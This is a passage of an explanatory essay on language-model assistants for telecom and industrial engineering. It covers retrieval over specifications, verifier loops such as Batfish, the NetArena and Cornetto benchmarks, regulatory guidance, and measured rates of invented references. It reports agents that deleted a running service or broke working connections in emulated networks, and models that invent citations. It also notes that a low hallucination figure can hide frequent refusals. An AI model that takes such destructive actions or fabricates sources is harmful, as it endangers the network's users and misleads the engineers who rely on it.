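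*DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on cross-references and changes to specifications over time. It finds an initial set of passages and searches them for phrases such as "See clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214". It looks up each clause by number in one database, then follows any references inside it, up to a set depth. A second database records every line that changed between successive versions of a clause. A third holds the change requests in which 3GPP members explained why they wanted a change, since the specifications leave the reasons out.

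To test how well the systems found cross-references, the researchers took passages from ten specifications and listed the references a reader would need to understand them. DeepSpecs found 71% of these references and Chat3GPP found 23%. Both also retrieved a lot of unneeded text. Only 19% of what DeepSpecs retrieved was on the list, compared with 7% for Chat3GPP.

They also collected 573 questions from a forum for telecom engineers and an educational website. A language model compared each system's answer with one that GPT-4o wrote without documents, and chose the better one. Its choices agreed with those of human experts in 92.4% of a sample of 144 pairs. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, DeepSpecs won 68.1% of the comparisons and Chat3GPP won 62.5%. On 350 further questions about why a specification had changed, DeepSpecs won 77.0% and Chat3GPP won 59.3%.

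These results show that the added structure helps, but a preferred answer can still be wrong. On the questions about changes, DeepSpecs averaged 3.05 out of 5 against a marking scheme. On the forum questions, the gap is also smaller with stronger models. GPT-4.1 won 87.2% of comparisons with no documents and 95.4% with DeepSpecs. Manvattira and colleagues warn that engineers who rely on cited answers without checking the specifications could misinterpret them or build equipment that does not comply.

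### How much text to cite

A citation can point to a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Single sentences seem best for checking because readers can find them quickly, and widely used tests of citation quality use short passages for that reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, using four open models of different sizes and 585 questions about long documents. Each model received the complete document, divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and cited the blocks by number. Because longer blocks contain more text, the researchers compared only statements whose citations covered similar amounts of text.

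The citation score combined precision (how many of the cited blocks were relevant) with recall (whether the blocks together supported the statement). In all 16 combinations of model and amount of text, the shortest blocks available scored worse than some longer size. Moving from the shortest blocks to the best size raised the score by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%. The best size was four to eight sentences in 12 of the 16 cases. Answer correctness hardly changed, by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

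In one example, a model correctly answered a question about the family of a man named Alberic III and cited the sentence that named him. The relationship was in the sentences that followed, so the citation did not establish the answer. The same problem arises in manuals when a table row gives a limit, the heading gives the release and a note underneath gives an exception.

The scoring somewhat favours long blocks, because a block counts as relevant if any part of it is. Recall does not have this bias, and it also usually peaked below the longest block size, which supports the preference for paragraphs. But the models were always given the right document, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how long people take to check each kind of citation. They report only their impression from marking 200 statements by hand. With blocks of one or two sentences, they often had to read further to judge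 a claim, and with blocks of 16 or more sentences, they spent their effort finding the relevant part. Until someone measures checking times, a paragraph or a table with its heading and notes looks like a sensible default for a technical assistant.

### Testing a change before making it

An engineer can't learn from a manual whether a particular set of commands will work in a particular network, because that depends on every other router. An engineer can often find out with a verifier, a program that tests a proposed configuration against formal rules or against the network behaviour it would produce. Batfish, which several of the studies below use, reads the configuration files of all the routers, calculates which routes each would choose, and reports where traffic would go, without any equipment running. An emulated network takes more effort to set up, because it runs real networking software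 on virtual devices, but it lets an engineer enter commands and see what happens after each one.

Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, were early to connect a language model to verifiers. They asked GPT-4 to translate a Cisco configuration into Juniper's format and found that its drafts were promising but full of errors. One rule in the original concerned 1.2.3.0/24, which stands for a block of 256 internet addresses. The Cisco rule ended in "ge 24", so that it also matched any smaller block inside that one, such as the half-sized 1.2.3.0/25. An error in this rule could go through the loop as follows:

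1. **Proposal.** GPT-4 translates the rule but leaves out the "ge 24" part, so the new rule matches only the full block.
2. **Failed check.** Campion, a verifier that compares two configurations, finds routes that the original and the translation treat differently.
3. **Error message.** A short script turns the result into plain English. The researchers' sample message names the route 1.2.3.0/25, which the original accepts and the translation rejects.
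4. **Revision.** GPT-4 tries the range "1.2.3.0/24-32", which is not valid in a Juniper list of this kind. Batfish catches the mistake, the script sends back the faulty line, and GPT-4 tries again.

GPT-4 eventually translated this rule correctly, although the researchers list the mismatch as one of two errors, out of eight, that the automatic messages could not fix. For the other, a person had to tell GPT-4 which condition to add. GPT-4 sometimes reintroduced an earlier error while fixing another, so revisions had to go through the earlier checks again. The whole translation took about 20 automatic messages and two from a person. A second task, to stop internet providers from sending traffic to each other through a customer's seven-router network, took about six automatic messages for each human one. Both tasks produced configurations that passed all the checks.

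The researchers had no programmatic access to GPT-4 and pasted in the messages by hand, so the experiment was only a demonstration of the idea. The form of the error message did matter. When the researchers described a failure of the whole network, GPT-4 went back and forth between wrong strategies. It did better when each message concerned one router and one rule.

### How good the first draft is

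The loop is worth building only if models make errors that a verifier would catch. The Cornetto benchmark gives an idea of how many such errors they make. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) generated 231 faulty networks of 20 to 754 devices, using the layouts of real networks. They inserted up to eight faults at a time from a library of 27, such as a wrong network number or a missing filter. The average network had about 16,100 lines of configuration, and the faults changed about 50 of them.

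Batfish compared each faulty network with the healthy original and listed the requirements it no longer met. These were of four kinds: traffic from a router can reach a destination, cannot reach it, passes through a certain router on the way, or spreads over a certain number of paths. A model received this list, the network layout and the configuration files, and had to find the faults and rewrite the faulty lines. Batfish then checked the result.

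The best of nine models, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else. On average, it restored 57.8% of all broken requirements. That total includes requirements broken by its own changes, which made up 8.6%. Claude 4.5 Opus was more cautious, restoring 44.2% with new breakages at 3.5%, and it fully repaired 24.3% of the networks. Models did worse in larger networks, and when a network had several faults, they often found one or two and stopped.

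Most of the leading models also did better when given the entire network's configuration than when given only the files that contained faults. Someone who pastes a single router's configuration into a chat window and asks what is wrong with it may therefore not get a correct diagnosis, even if the fault is in that file.

Each model had one attempt, with no chance to revise its repair using Batfish's results. Cornetto therefore measures the first draft a loop would start from, and since the models date from late 2025, newer ones may well start from a better one. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that automatic repair needs a verifier in a closed loop, though their experiment does not test how much such a loop would improve the results. GPT-5.2's typical repair restored over half of what was broken, which an engineer under pressure could easily mistake for success. Using Batfish as a gate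 would have kept every incomplete repair off the network, as long as the problem fell under one of the four requirements.

### Letting the model try things out

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses emulators to test agents, which are models that can run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. The agents had to plan the capacity of a data centre, repair routes in an emulated network, and correct the rules that control which parts of an online shop can communicate. The benchmark generates new questions for each test, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. It scores the final state of the network and the time taken, and checks whether each step was safe.

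Checking each step can reveal problems that a check of the finished configuration would miss. An agent may cut off a working service, restore it two commands later and finish with a correct network. On real equipment, users would have lost the service in the meantime. Zhou and colleagues list failures in which one model assigned wrong addresses and broke working connections, and another deleted a running part of the shop.

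Average performance was between 13% and 38% on large sets of realistic questions, and even the best agent got fewer than 60% right. All five agents used GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-72B, models from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ability. Large tests are still needed, however. Two of the agents looked about equally safe on 150 questions about the online shop, but one was clearly riskier when tested on 2,000. A company that tries assistants on only a few dozen old trouble tickets could therefore choose the wrong one.

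The low scores also show the limits of outside checks. Agents in the repair tasks often failed even though they could see the results of their commands and try again. Feedback from a network exposes a bad repair, but a weak model may be unable to produce a better one. Mondal and colleagues had a person step in at that point.

Test results can also help improve a model. Zhou and colleagues trained a very small model in their emulated network, with a reward of 100 points for a correct fix, 10 for a valid diagnostic command and −100 for an invalid one. Before training, the model produced phrases such as "try to ping", which is not a command. Afterwards it issued valid diagnostic commands but still made few correct repairs.

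### When the document is missing, old or for another version

3GPP's specifications are unusually well suited to searching. 3GPP publishes them openly as Word files, each with a version number and consistent clause numbering, and DeepSpecs depends on that consistency. A company's own collection is more likely to have scanned manuals, old procedures and gaps, and TelcoAI cannot yet read PDFs with scanned images. A standard also describes what equipment should do, but a particular router may have a fault or lack an optional feature.

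Out-of-date documents are more dangerous than missing ones because an assistant can cite them accurately and still be wrong, as with the release 5 guide to the Q40. TelcoAI's filter would exclude that guide only if the question named the release, and an engineer in a hurry may not name it.

Defenders reply that people can inspect a collection of documents, which they can't do with the text a model learned in training. Somebody can list the manuals in the collection, see that the guide for release 7 is missing, and add it the same day. An empty search result is also unambiguous, so the software around the model can report "no document found" without relying on the model to flag that it lacks an answer.

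Cisco's *Engineering trust* describes a troubleshooting assistant with a local store of verified commands for several versions of Cisco's operating systems, along with device configurations and vendor documentation. Every statement the assistant makes must link to a log, a measurement or the output of a command. An assistant that can read the state of a device could also check which release is running and search only the documents for that release, so the engineer would not have to remember it. The design is sensible, but Cisco is describing its own product and gives no test results.

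### What a test leaves out

As Mondal and colleagues put it, "a verifier cannot prove correctness without a specification", and specifications are usually incomplete. Cornetto's requirements apply to a network in which every link is working, so a repair that removed a backup path could pass, and the mistake would be discovered only when the main path failed. Protogeros and colleagues note that verifiers do not cover every protocol and sometimes model complicated behaviour inaccurately.

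An emulated network is closer to a real one but still simplified. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that an agent that succeeds in an emulator is ready for deployment, because real networks have missing measurements, hidden dependencies and settings that have drifted over the years. A virtual switch may also accept frames that the physical Q40 would discard. Testing cannot show that a standard requires a certain timer, since equipment may work well while violating the standard.

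Much of the work of specifying a network can be automated, which is the best reply to the problem of incomplete specifications. The networks in Cornetto had an average of 12,700 requirements each, which nobody would write by hand, and the researchers extracted them from the healthy configuration. An engineer planning a change to a working network can similarly calculate its behaviour before and after the change and look at every difference. Any unintended difference is a reason to stop. A person still needs to describe the intended change, and if the network is already broken, the comparison needs a configuration saved before the fault.

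Because the two branches fail in different places, most of their defenders would use both. The table shows how they divide some typical questions.

| Question | The right document | A test |
|---|---|---|
| What is the largest frame a Q40 accepts under release 7? | Gives the limit | Needs a real Q40 |
| Does the standard require this timer? | Gives the clause | Cannot tell |
| Will this new filter cut off the hospital? | Explains the command, but does not describe this network | Can tell, if the hospital's connection is among the requirements |
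| Will calls still connect if this link fails? | Describes the intended design | Can tell, if the test removes the link |

The problem with the Optus upgrade would have been hard to catch with either kind of check. The plan matched its approved document, and the final configuration might also have passed, because the missing step mattered only during the work. A rehearsal on an emulated network might have exposed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to include an emergency call.

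## The case for keeping language models out of safety decisions

A test catches only the failures that somebody thought to look for. Some authorities would rather not depend on a language model where a missed failure could injure people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by nine agencies from seven countries, takes that position. CISA wrote it with the FBI, the NSA and the national cybersecurity bodies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for companies that run operational technology, the systems that monitor or control physical processes such as those in power grids and water plants.

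In the reliability entry of a table of risks, the agencies write that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions in industry on its own. They add that it can hallucinate, which would give operators false information, and conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They list unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment and halted production as consequences. The entry gives no error rate, so the conclusion is a judgement about prudence rather than a measurement.

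The agencies mean only physical safety, which covers a wrong pressure limit for a pump but not a wrong frame size on an office network. The entry doesn't explain what counts as a safety *decision*, which is an important omission.

### Where language models sit in a plant

The agencies describe plants using the Purdue model, a common way of sorting industrial equipment into layers, from the sensor on a pipe up to the office computer.

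| Level | What is there | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supply data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control screens for a process or production line | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Systems that supervise the whole site | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
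| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work and data analysis |

A predictive model here is usually a program trained on sensor readings to forecast one thing, such as when a bearing will fail. Language models appear mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners describe common practice in the table and do not forbid language models at lower levels, but they prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no lasting access to the plant's network.

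This separation stops a faulty or hacked assistant from sending commands to a controller, but it can't stop an engineer from reading an incorrect pressure limit from the assistant on an office computer at level 4 and typing it into a controller at level 1.

### What the agencies ask for

The agencies hold that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools they use. They want companies to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, and to build in points where an operator can intervene. They also want staff to know how to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a second temperature sensor or their own senses.

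Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies advise companies to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and to write down how to bypass or replace the system. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills needed for manual operation. For a reference assistant, the equivalent fallback is a current manual that engineers still know how to use, which a company loses if it neglects its manuals because everyone asks the assistant.

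Vendors should tell customers if they find signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and customers should control when AI features are on. The duty to disclose makes sense for a specific defect, such as a wrong torque value for a particular pump. It is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer knows from the start that it will sometimes give bad advice. A useful notice would have to name the equipment or kinds of question the model gets wrong.

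In its summary of the guidance, NSA (2025) advises companies to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. This advice is milder than a ban, and most of the guidance is about using AI carefully.

### The engineering argument

In that entry, the agencies give hallucination as the only reason for their finding about language models. Safety engineers have three other reasons for doubt, which would remain even if hallucinations became rare.

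A language model's answers can vary. Because developers build in randomness, a model that gives the right shutdown sequence in a test may give a different one in an emergency. This is probably the weakest of the three reasons, because developers can remove most of the randomness, and a program that gives the same wrong answer every time is no safer. The more serious problem is that a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer, and no tester can try every wording.

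A model's behaviour also changes with each update. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, did better than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's tests and worse on others, so a plant that had tested the old model would have had to repeat its tests on the new one. A company can avoid unannounced changes by running a fixed copy of a model on its own machines, but it would then have to supply new facts through retrieval and test again whenever the documents changed.

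The lack of a specification is the hardest problem to overcome. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, has a written definition of the programming language, so testers can work out what it should do with any program and compare that with what it does. A specification for a general assistant would have to include the right answer to every question an engineer might ask, and anyone who had those answers would have little need for the assistant. Narrower tasks are easier to specify. "Return the page that states the pressure limit for this pump and this edition" has a definite right answer, and a company could test it across its whole collection of manuals.

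NIST, the American standards institute, appears to be moving towards narrower systems of this kind. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, describe the institute's plan for a guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. They say the sector's stringent requirements include deterministic behaviour (the same output for the same input), explainability and fail-safe operation. Their examples of suitable systems include diagnostic assistants, but these are deterministic and give reasons an auditor can trace, unlike an ordinary chat assistant.

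### How safety engineers classify their tools

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as one that closes a gas valve when a flame goes out. The main international standard for it is IEC 61508. In *IEC 61508*, a presentation for the testing company UL Solutions, EL-Sayed (2024) explains that hardware can fail at random through wear, while software fails because of mistakes by people or their tools during development. Engineers therefore sort the tools they use to write safety software by the harm an error in the tool could do.

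| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Example | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot reach the finished software through the tool's output | Text editor | A reason for choosing it, but no qualification |
| T2 | May leave a defect undiscovered, but cannot create one | Program that scans code for faults | Qualification of each new version |
| T3 | May put a defect into the finished software | Compiler | The same, plus evidence that the tool conforms to its specification |

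LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* describes qualification as the process of showing that a tool is unlikely to make the finished system unsafe, either because it makes few errors or because its errors can do no harm. The engineering software company Ansys sells one T2 tool with a set of tests that customers run after installation. According to Ansys' *Tool Qualification Kit*, the tests check whether the tool "behaves exactly as specified". This check is possible because the tool has a written specification.

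Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* explains that aviation has its own standard for tools, DO-330, with five qualification levels instead of three classes. The level depends on what an error in the tool could do and on how critical the aircraft software is. A tool needs qualification only if it replaces or automates a required step and engineers don't verify its output by other means.

An assistant that advises a person fits these classes badly. Suppose an engineer is writing the software that closes the gas valve. If she asks the assistant to explain a clause in the burner's manual, it looks like a T1 tool, because none of its output goes into the software. If she asks it to look for mistakes in her code, it becomes a T2 tool, and if she pastes in code that it wrote, it becomes a T3 tool. She could use it in all three ways in one afternoon, and nobody could show that it meets the T3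 requirement.

The T1 case is the most troubling for a reference tool. If the assistant misstates how fast the valve must close and the engineer types that figure into her program, the error enters the software. EL-Sayed criticises IEC 61508 for exempting T1 tools from both qualification and risk analysis, even when their errors could affect safety. The classes also cover only tools for developing safety software, so they do not apply when an operator asks an assistant about an alarm in a running plant.

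A draft of the third edition, part of which IEC (2025) circulated for comment in February 2025, would classify tools by risk. A tool would not need qualification if its errors had a negligible effect compared with human errors. For a tool that could put errors into the most critical functions, the required level of confidence would fall from 4 to 1 if users could catch those errors directly in the tool's input or output. By that reasoning, an assistant would need much less evidence if engineers compared its every answer with the manual than if its answers went straight into use, but the lower requirement is justified only if engineers actually make the comparison.

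Some specialists think the existing standards are adequate. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* puts AI that assists engineers without making automated decisions in class B2, one step less critical than AI that makes such decisions. The consultancy argues that engineers can establish confidence in B2 tools with IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart, ISO 26262. The class labels match those in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. Validas works in tool qualification and has an interest in the answer, but its argument is reasonable for a narrow assistant with a fixed version and a defined task. A general chatbot lacks the necessary specification, so someone would still have to write one.

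A more promising route is to qualify the verifier rather than the model. A verifier such as Batfish resembles a T2 tool, since it can miss a defect but doesn't write the configuration. It gives the same result for the same files, and its rules can serve as a specification. If every configuration must pass the verifier before it reaches the network, the safety case depends much less on the language model that wrote the configuration.

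### Binding rules and advice

The agencies' guidance is voluntary, as CISA and its partners state in their disclaimer, and NIST's guide will be advice too. The IEC 61508 standard binds a company only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main obligations for critical infrastructure do not yet apply as of December 2026.

The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements that include human oversight. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to critical infrastructure and from 2 August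 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before the December 2027 date will generally be exempt from the rules unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. The European Union states in the preamble that systems meant solely for functions such as user assistance or performance optimisation do not count. Orrick adds that a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

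The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, before the amendment, excludes from the high-risk class systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented". Its examples of excluded systems include a reference assistant that helps staff use a technical guide for network maintenance, and AI that manages trouble tickets. The high-risk class does include a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre and a system that looks for anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown.

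Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. In the grid example, the system is high-risk even though a person may make the final decision to shut down. The draft is less consistent elsewhere. It treats a real-time translation tool for transport staff as high-risk because clear communication contributes to safety, although the tool only passes on information. An assistant that explains a maintenance manual also passes on information, and a mistake in its explanation could be just as dangerous.

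The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) leaves three gaps that matter for engineers. A general chatbot does not become high-risk when someone asks it about a shutdown, because its provider never intended that use. The draft also requires a safety component to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so an assistant whose bad advice cut off emergency calls would probably not qualify, even though the definition of critical digital infrastructure covers public telephone networks. And the rules apply only where a member state has formally identified the operator as critical. The final text may differ, and the draft states that the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

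The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, and requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. The Act's critical infrastructure category excludes nuclear energy production because other treaties and laws govern it, although the European Commission notes that the category could include the electrical parts of a nuclear plant. None of these provisions bans language models from safety decisions, so the agencies' position is stricter than the law.

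### Advice and decisions

Supporters of reference assistants can accept the agencies' finding and argue that it does not apply to these tools, because the engineer who sets the valve makes the decision even when an assistant supplies the pressure limit. The agencies' wording partly supports this reading. They doubt that AI can make critical decisions *independently*, and elsewhere they are less concerned about systems that only make recommendations.

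Their reason, however, also applies to advice. The harm they describe begins when an operator receives false information and acts on it, and in that case a person has made the decision in name only. It seems more useful to ask what the engineer can rely on besides the answer. If the assistant points her to page 12 of the pump's manual and she reads the limit there, the manual supports her decision. If she asks whether it is safe to restart the pump and restarts it because the reply is yes, she has in effect left the decision to the model. Whether the same assistant is acceptable can therefore depend on the question.

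A rule along these lines would allow a model to find documents, explain terms and draft changes for a verifier to test. It would forbid anyone from relying on an unchecked answer to take a step that could injure somebody. Its weakness is that it depends on engineers to notice which kind of question they are asking, and to check answers even when tired or in a hurry.

### What a ban would cost

A wider ban on any use of language models by staff who run dangerous equipment would be simpler to state but hard to enforce, because anyone with a phone can describe an alarm to a public chatbot. The company would then have no record of the question or the answer, and no control over which documents the model searched. Staff might also paste in network diagrams or equipment lists, which CISA and its partners describe as highly valuable to attackers.

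Defenders of a ban can reply that companies keep many safety rules even though people break them in private. A ban also means that nobody may justify a procedure by saying a chatbot recommended it, but the narrower rule about safety decisions is enough to achieve this. If staff have an approved assistant that searches the right manuals and keeps records, they have less reason to use another one secretly, and the company can use the records to see which answers were wrong.

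A stronger objection is that the alternatives to language models are also fallible. At Optus, engineers followed an approved procedure that lacked a necessary step. EL-Sayed lists ambiguous manuals and incorrect data entry among the causes of systematic faults. A colleague woken in the night may misremember a limit, and the manual may be two releases old. If an assistant is right more often than these sources, keeping it away from engineers could cause accidents. A fair comparison would put the same questions to all of them under the same time pressure and count delays as well as errors.

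Even if manuals, colleagues and language models had equal error rates, people would find and correct their mistakes in different ways. A vendor that discovers a wrong limit in a manual can send a correction to every customer with that edition. Engineers know a colleague's field of experience and can ask him how he knows something. A model's wrong answer may appear in one conversation and not in the next, which makes it harder to trace and withdraw. If thousands of engineers use the same model, they may also share its blind spots, so a second opinion from another engineer may be less independent than it looks.

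Timing also favours the strict position. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American infrastructure, warn that growing reliance on AI will leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that those utilities have struggled with cyber threats since. They recommend building in resilience now, while changes are still affordable, rather than keeping AI out. For an operator who cannot yet check an assistant's answers, though, the comparison favours starting with the strict rule, since it is easier to allow a use later than to remove one that staff have come to depend on.

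## How often models invent references, and whether the rate is falling

Published rates of invented references range from zero to 98%, because researchers have tested different models, with and without search, and have counted different things as invented. If models will soon stop inventing references, a rule that engineers must check every answer looks less necessary, and outside checks and bans can be treated as temporary. Even if the rate fell to zero, some cited sources would not support the answer, but engineers would at least know that the sources existed.

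### How an existence check works

An existence check is a search for a cited document in a catalogue or at its web address. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, describe one for scientific papers:

1. Software splits the reference into its parts, including the title and the DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article.
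2. It looks up the DOI in Crossref, a public registry of publications, and retrieves the title that belongs to it.
3. It compares this title with the cited one and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.9 is a match.
4. It also searches Crossref for the cited title and applies the same threshold to the best of the first ten results.

A reference passes if either lookup succeeds. The check ignores authors, years and journals, which often differ between versions of the same paper.

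The measured rate of invented references can depend heavily on how closely a reference must match a real one to pass. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and gave each a match score out of 100, based mostly on the title. With a pass mark of 80, the share of references counted as invented ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across the models. With a pass mark of 65, it ranged from 9.3% to 23.8%. A separate model with web search checked 75 references that scored between the two marks and judged 71 real. The lower range is therefore probably more accurate, and many of the references counted as invented at the higher mark were real papers with garbled details.

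Faults in a catalogue can also make a real work look invented. Aaron Tay, of Singapore Management University's library, ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker. It flagged seven, all of them real works whose records had faults such as a missing DOI or a changed title. A more lenient checker raises fewer false alarms but misses more invented references. In a comparison in *CiteAnchor* (2026), one system flagged 149 valid references and missed 23 invented ones, while another flagged 54 and missed 89. For safety-relevant work the first system seems preferable, since checking a false alarm usually takes only a few minutes.

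### Documents that public catalogues do not list

References to scientific papers are easy to check, but a vendor's installation guide usually has no DOI, and a company's own procedures appear in no public catalogue. A Crossref search would therefore wrongly flag nearly all of these documents as invented. The company could instead check references to its procedures against its own document register, provided that the register is complete and includes old editions.

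ISO's public catalogue shows whether a standard exists, but checking a clause number requires the full text, which ISO sells. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports a check of its own references. The check found wrong clause numbers for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, in seven rows of a table and in a worked example. It could not confirm the control numbers cited from ISO/IEC 27001 because the text was behind a paywall. A catalogue search alone would not have flagged any of these references, since both standards exist.

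*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checks web addresses in two steps. Software requests the page and, if it is dead, searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, for a copy showing that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the page probably never existed, although the archive has gaps. In one of the paper's experiments, timeouts, paywalls and sites that block automated visitors left between 10% and 20% of addresses unclassified. The check could be less reliable on vendors' support sites, where a login page may load whether or not the manual behind it exists.

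### Scoring lists of different lengths

Abu Ahmad and colleagues devised a measure called CiteVal to compare models that give different numbers of references. A model that gives twenty references may include more real ones, but also more invented ones, than a model that gives a single safe reference, which makes no errors but is little help. For each question, n is the number of references the model gives, v is the number that pass the existence check, and M is the median number of references across all the models and questions in the test.

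precision = v/n

recall = v/M or 1, whichever is smaller

CiteVal = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line is F1, a standard average of precision and recall. Here both concern only whether the references exist. Suppose M is 10. A model that gives four references, all real, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so it scores 0.57. A model that gives twelve, nine of them real, has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9, so it scores 0.82.

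The longer list scores higher despite its three invented references. If M were 5, as in the researchers' own test, the shorter list would score higher, by 0.89 to 0.86. The ranking therefore depends on how many references other models give. An engineer who has to track down every reference may care more about precision alone.

Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, had an average CiteVal of 0.45, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o-mini, which did not search. Extra training on scientific papers lowered the score of Tulu 2, a large open model, from 0.30 to 0.18. A model trained on a company's own manuals may therefore not cite them correctly.

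### Older and newer models

The ten models Naser tested could not search, and none was a flagship. Of the four research fields tested, structural engineering had the highest rate of invention (50.1% with the stricter pass mark) and AI research the lowest (26.6%). Naser suggests that the training text contains less structural engineering because that field publishes mainly in subscription journals. Naser tested references to research papers, but many vendor manuals are probably just as scarce in training text.

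The test included two pairs of older and newer models. OpenAI's small model improved between generations and Anthropic's got worse, at either pass mark.

In law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) covers a longer period. The Princeton researchers gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models, each once the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number. The rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, but was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Obscure cases do not seem to explain the rise, since the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases of all. In a shorter account, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the researchers conclude that free and cheap models are probably not improving at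 legal citation.

Programmers meet a similar error when a model tells them to install a software package that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats a 2024 test of this on five newer models. Each model invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages it named, and the best did no better than the best model in the 2024 test.

| What the models cited | Older model | Newer model |
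|---|---|---|
| Research papers (pass mark 65) | GPT-4o-mini, 16.7% | GPT-5-mini, 9.3% |
| Research papers (pass mark 65) | Claude Haiku 3.5, 19.2% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 22.8% |
| Court cases | GPT-4o of 2024, 1.23% | GPT-5.1, 6.57% |
| Software packages (best model in each test) | GPT-4 Turbo, 3.59% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.63% |

Only one of the four comparisons shows a clear improvement. But the newer models in the table are small ones or the free default, so the comparisons provide little evidence about the strongest models.

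Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did include flagship models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, again without search. They asked each model to supply the missing reference in 69 passages from biomedical papers. Invented references made up 55.4% of all responses, and 35.3% of those from the five models released in 2026. The lower rate for the newer models looks like progress, though the researchers caution that it may be partly due to more recent training text. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was one that the published paper had invented, which may have made the task harder than an ordinary request.

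Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were invented. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and invented 13.0%. Opus 4.8's rate was therefore low because it often declined to answer, not because it recalled papers more accurately. A developer could make the model look more knowledgeable than it is by publishing only the 10.2% figure.

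### Requests that invite invention

The rate also depends on what the user asks for. When Naser asked for recent papers, 74.1% of the references failed the stricter test, compared with 55.0% for classic papers. Both figures are well above the overall rate of 42%, probably because the overall rate includes prompts that supplied a list of real papers to choose from. If so, the rates for individual models understate how often they invent references when answering from memory.

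*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the share of invented references rose from 27.61% for papers from 2000 to 98.75% for papers from 2025. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) tried five sets of instructions on four models without search. No model had more than 47.5% of its references confirmed as real under any set of instructions, and restricting the years of publication caused some of the steepest drops in that share. Engineers usually need the current edition of a manual, which is the kind of document least likely to be in the training data that a model without search relies on.

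In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot produce 36 academic documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while looser prompts more often led to unsupported claims. The abstract includes neither the rates nor whether the systems could search. A company template that requires a source for every sentence might therefore replace unsupported claims with invented references, although these are at least easier to detect.

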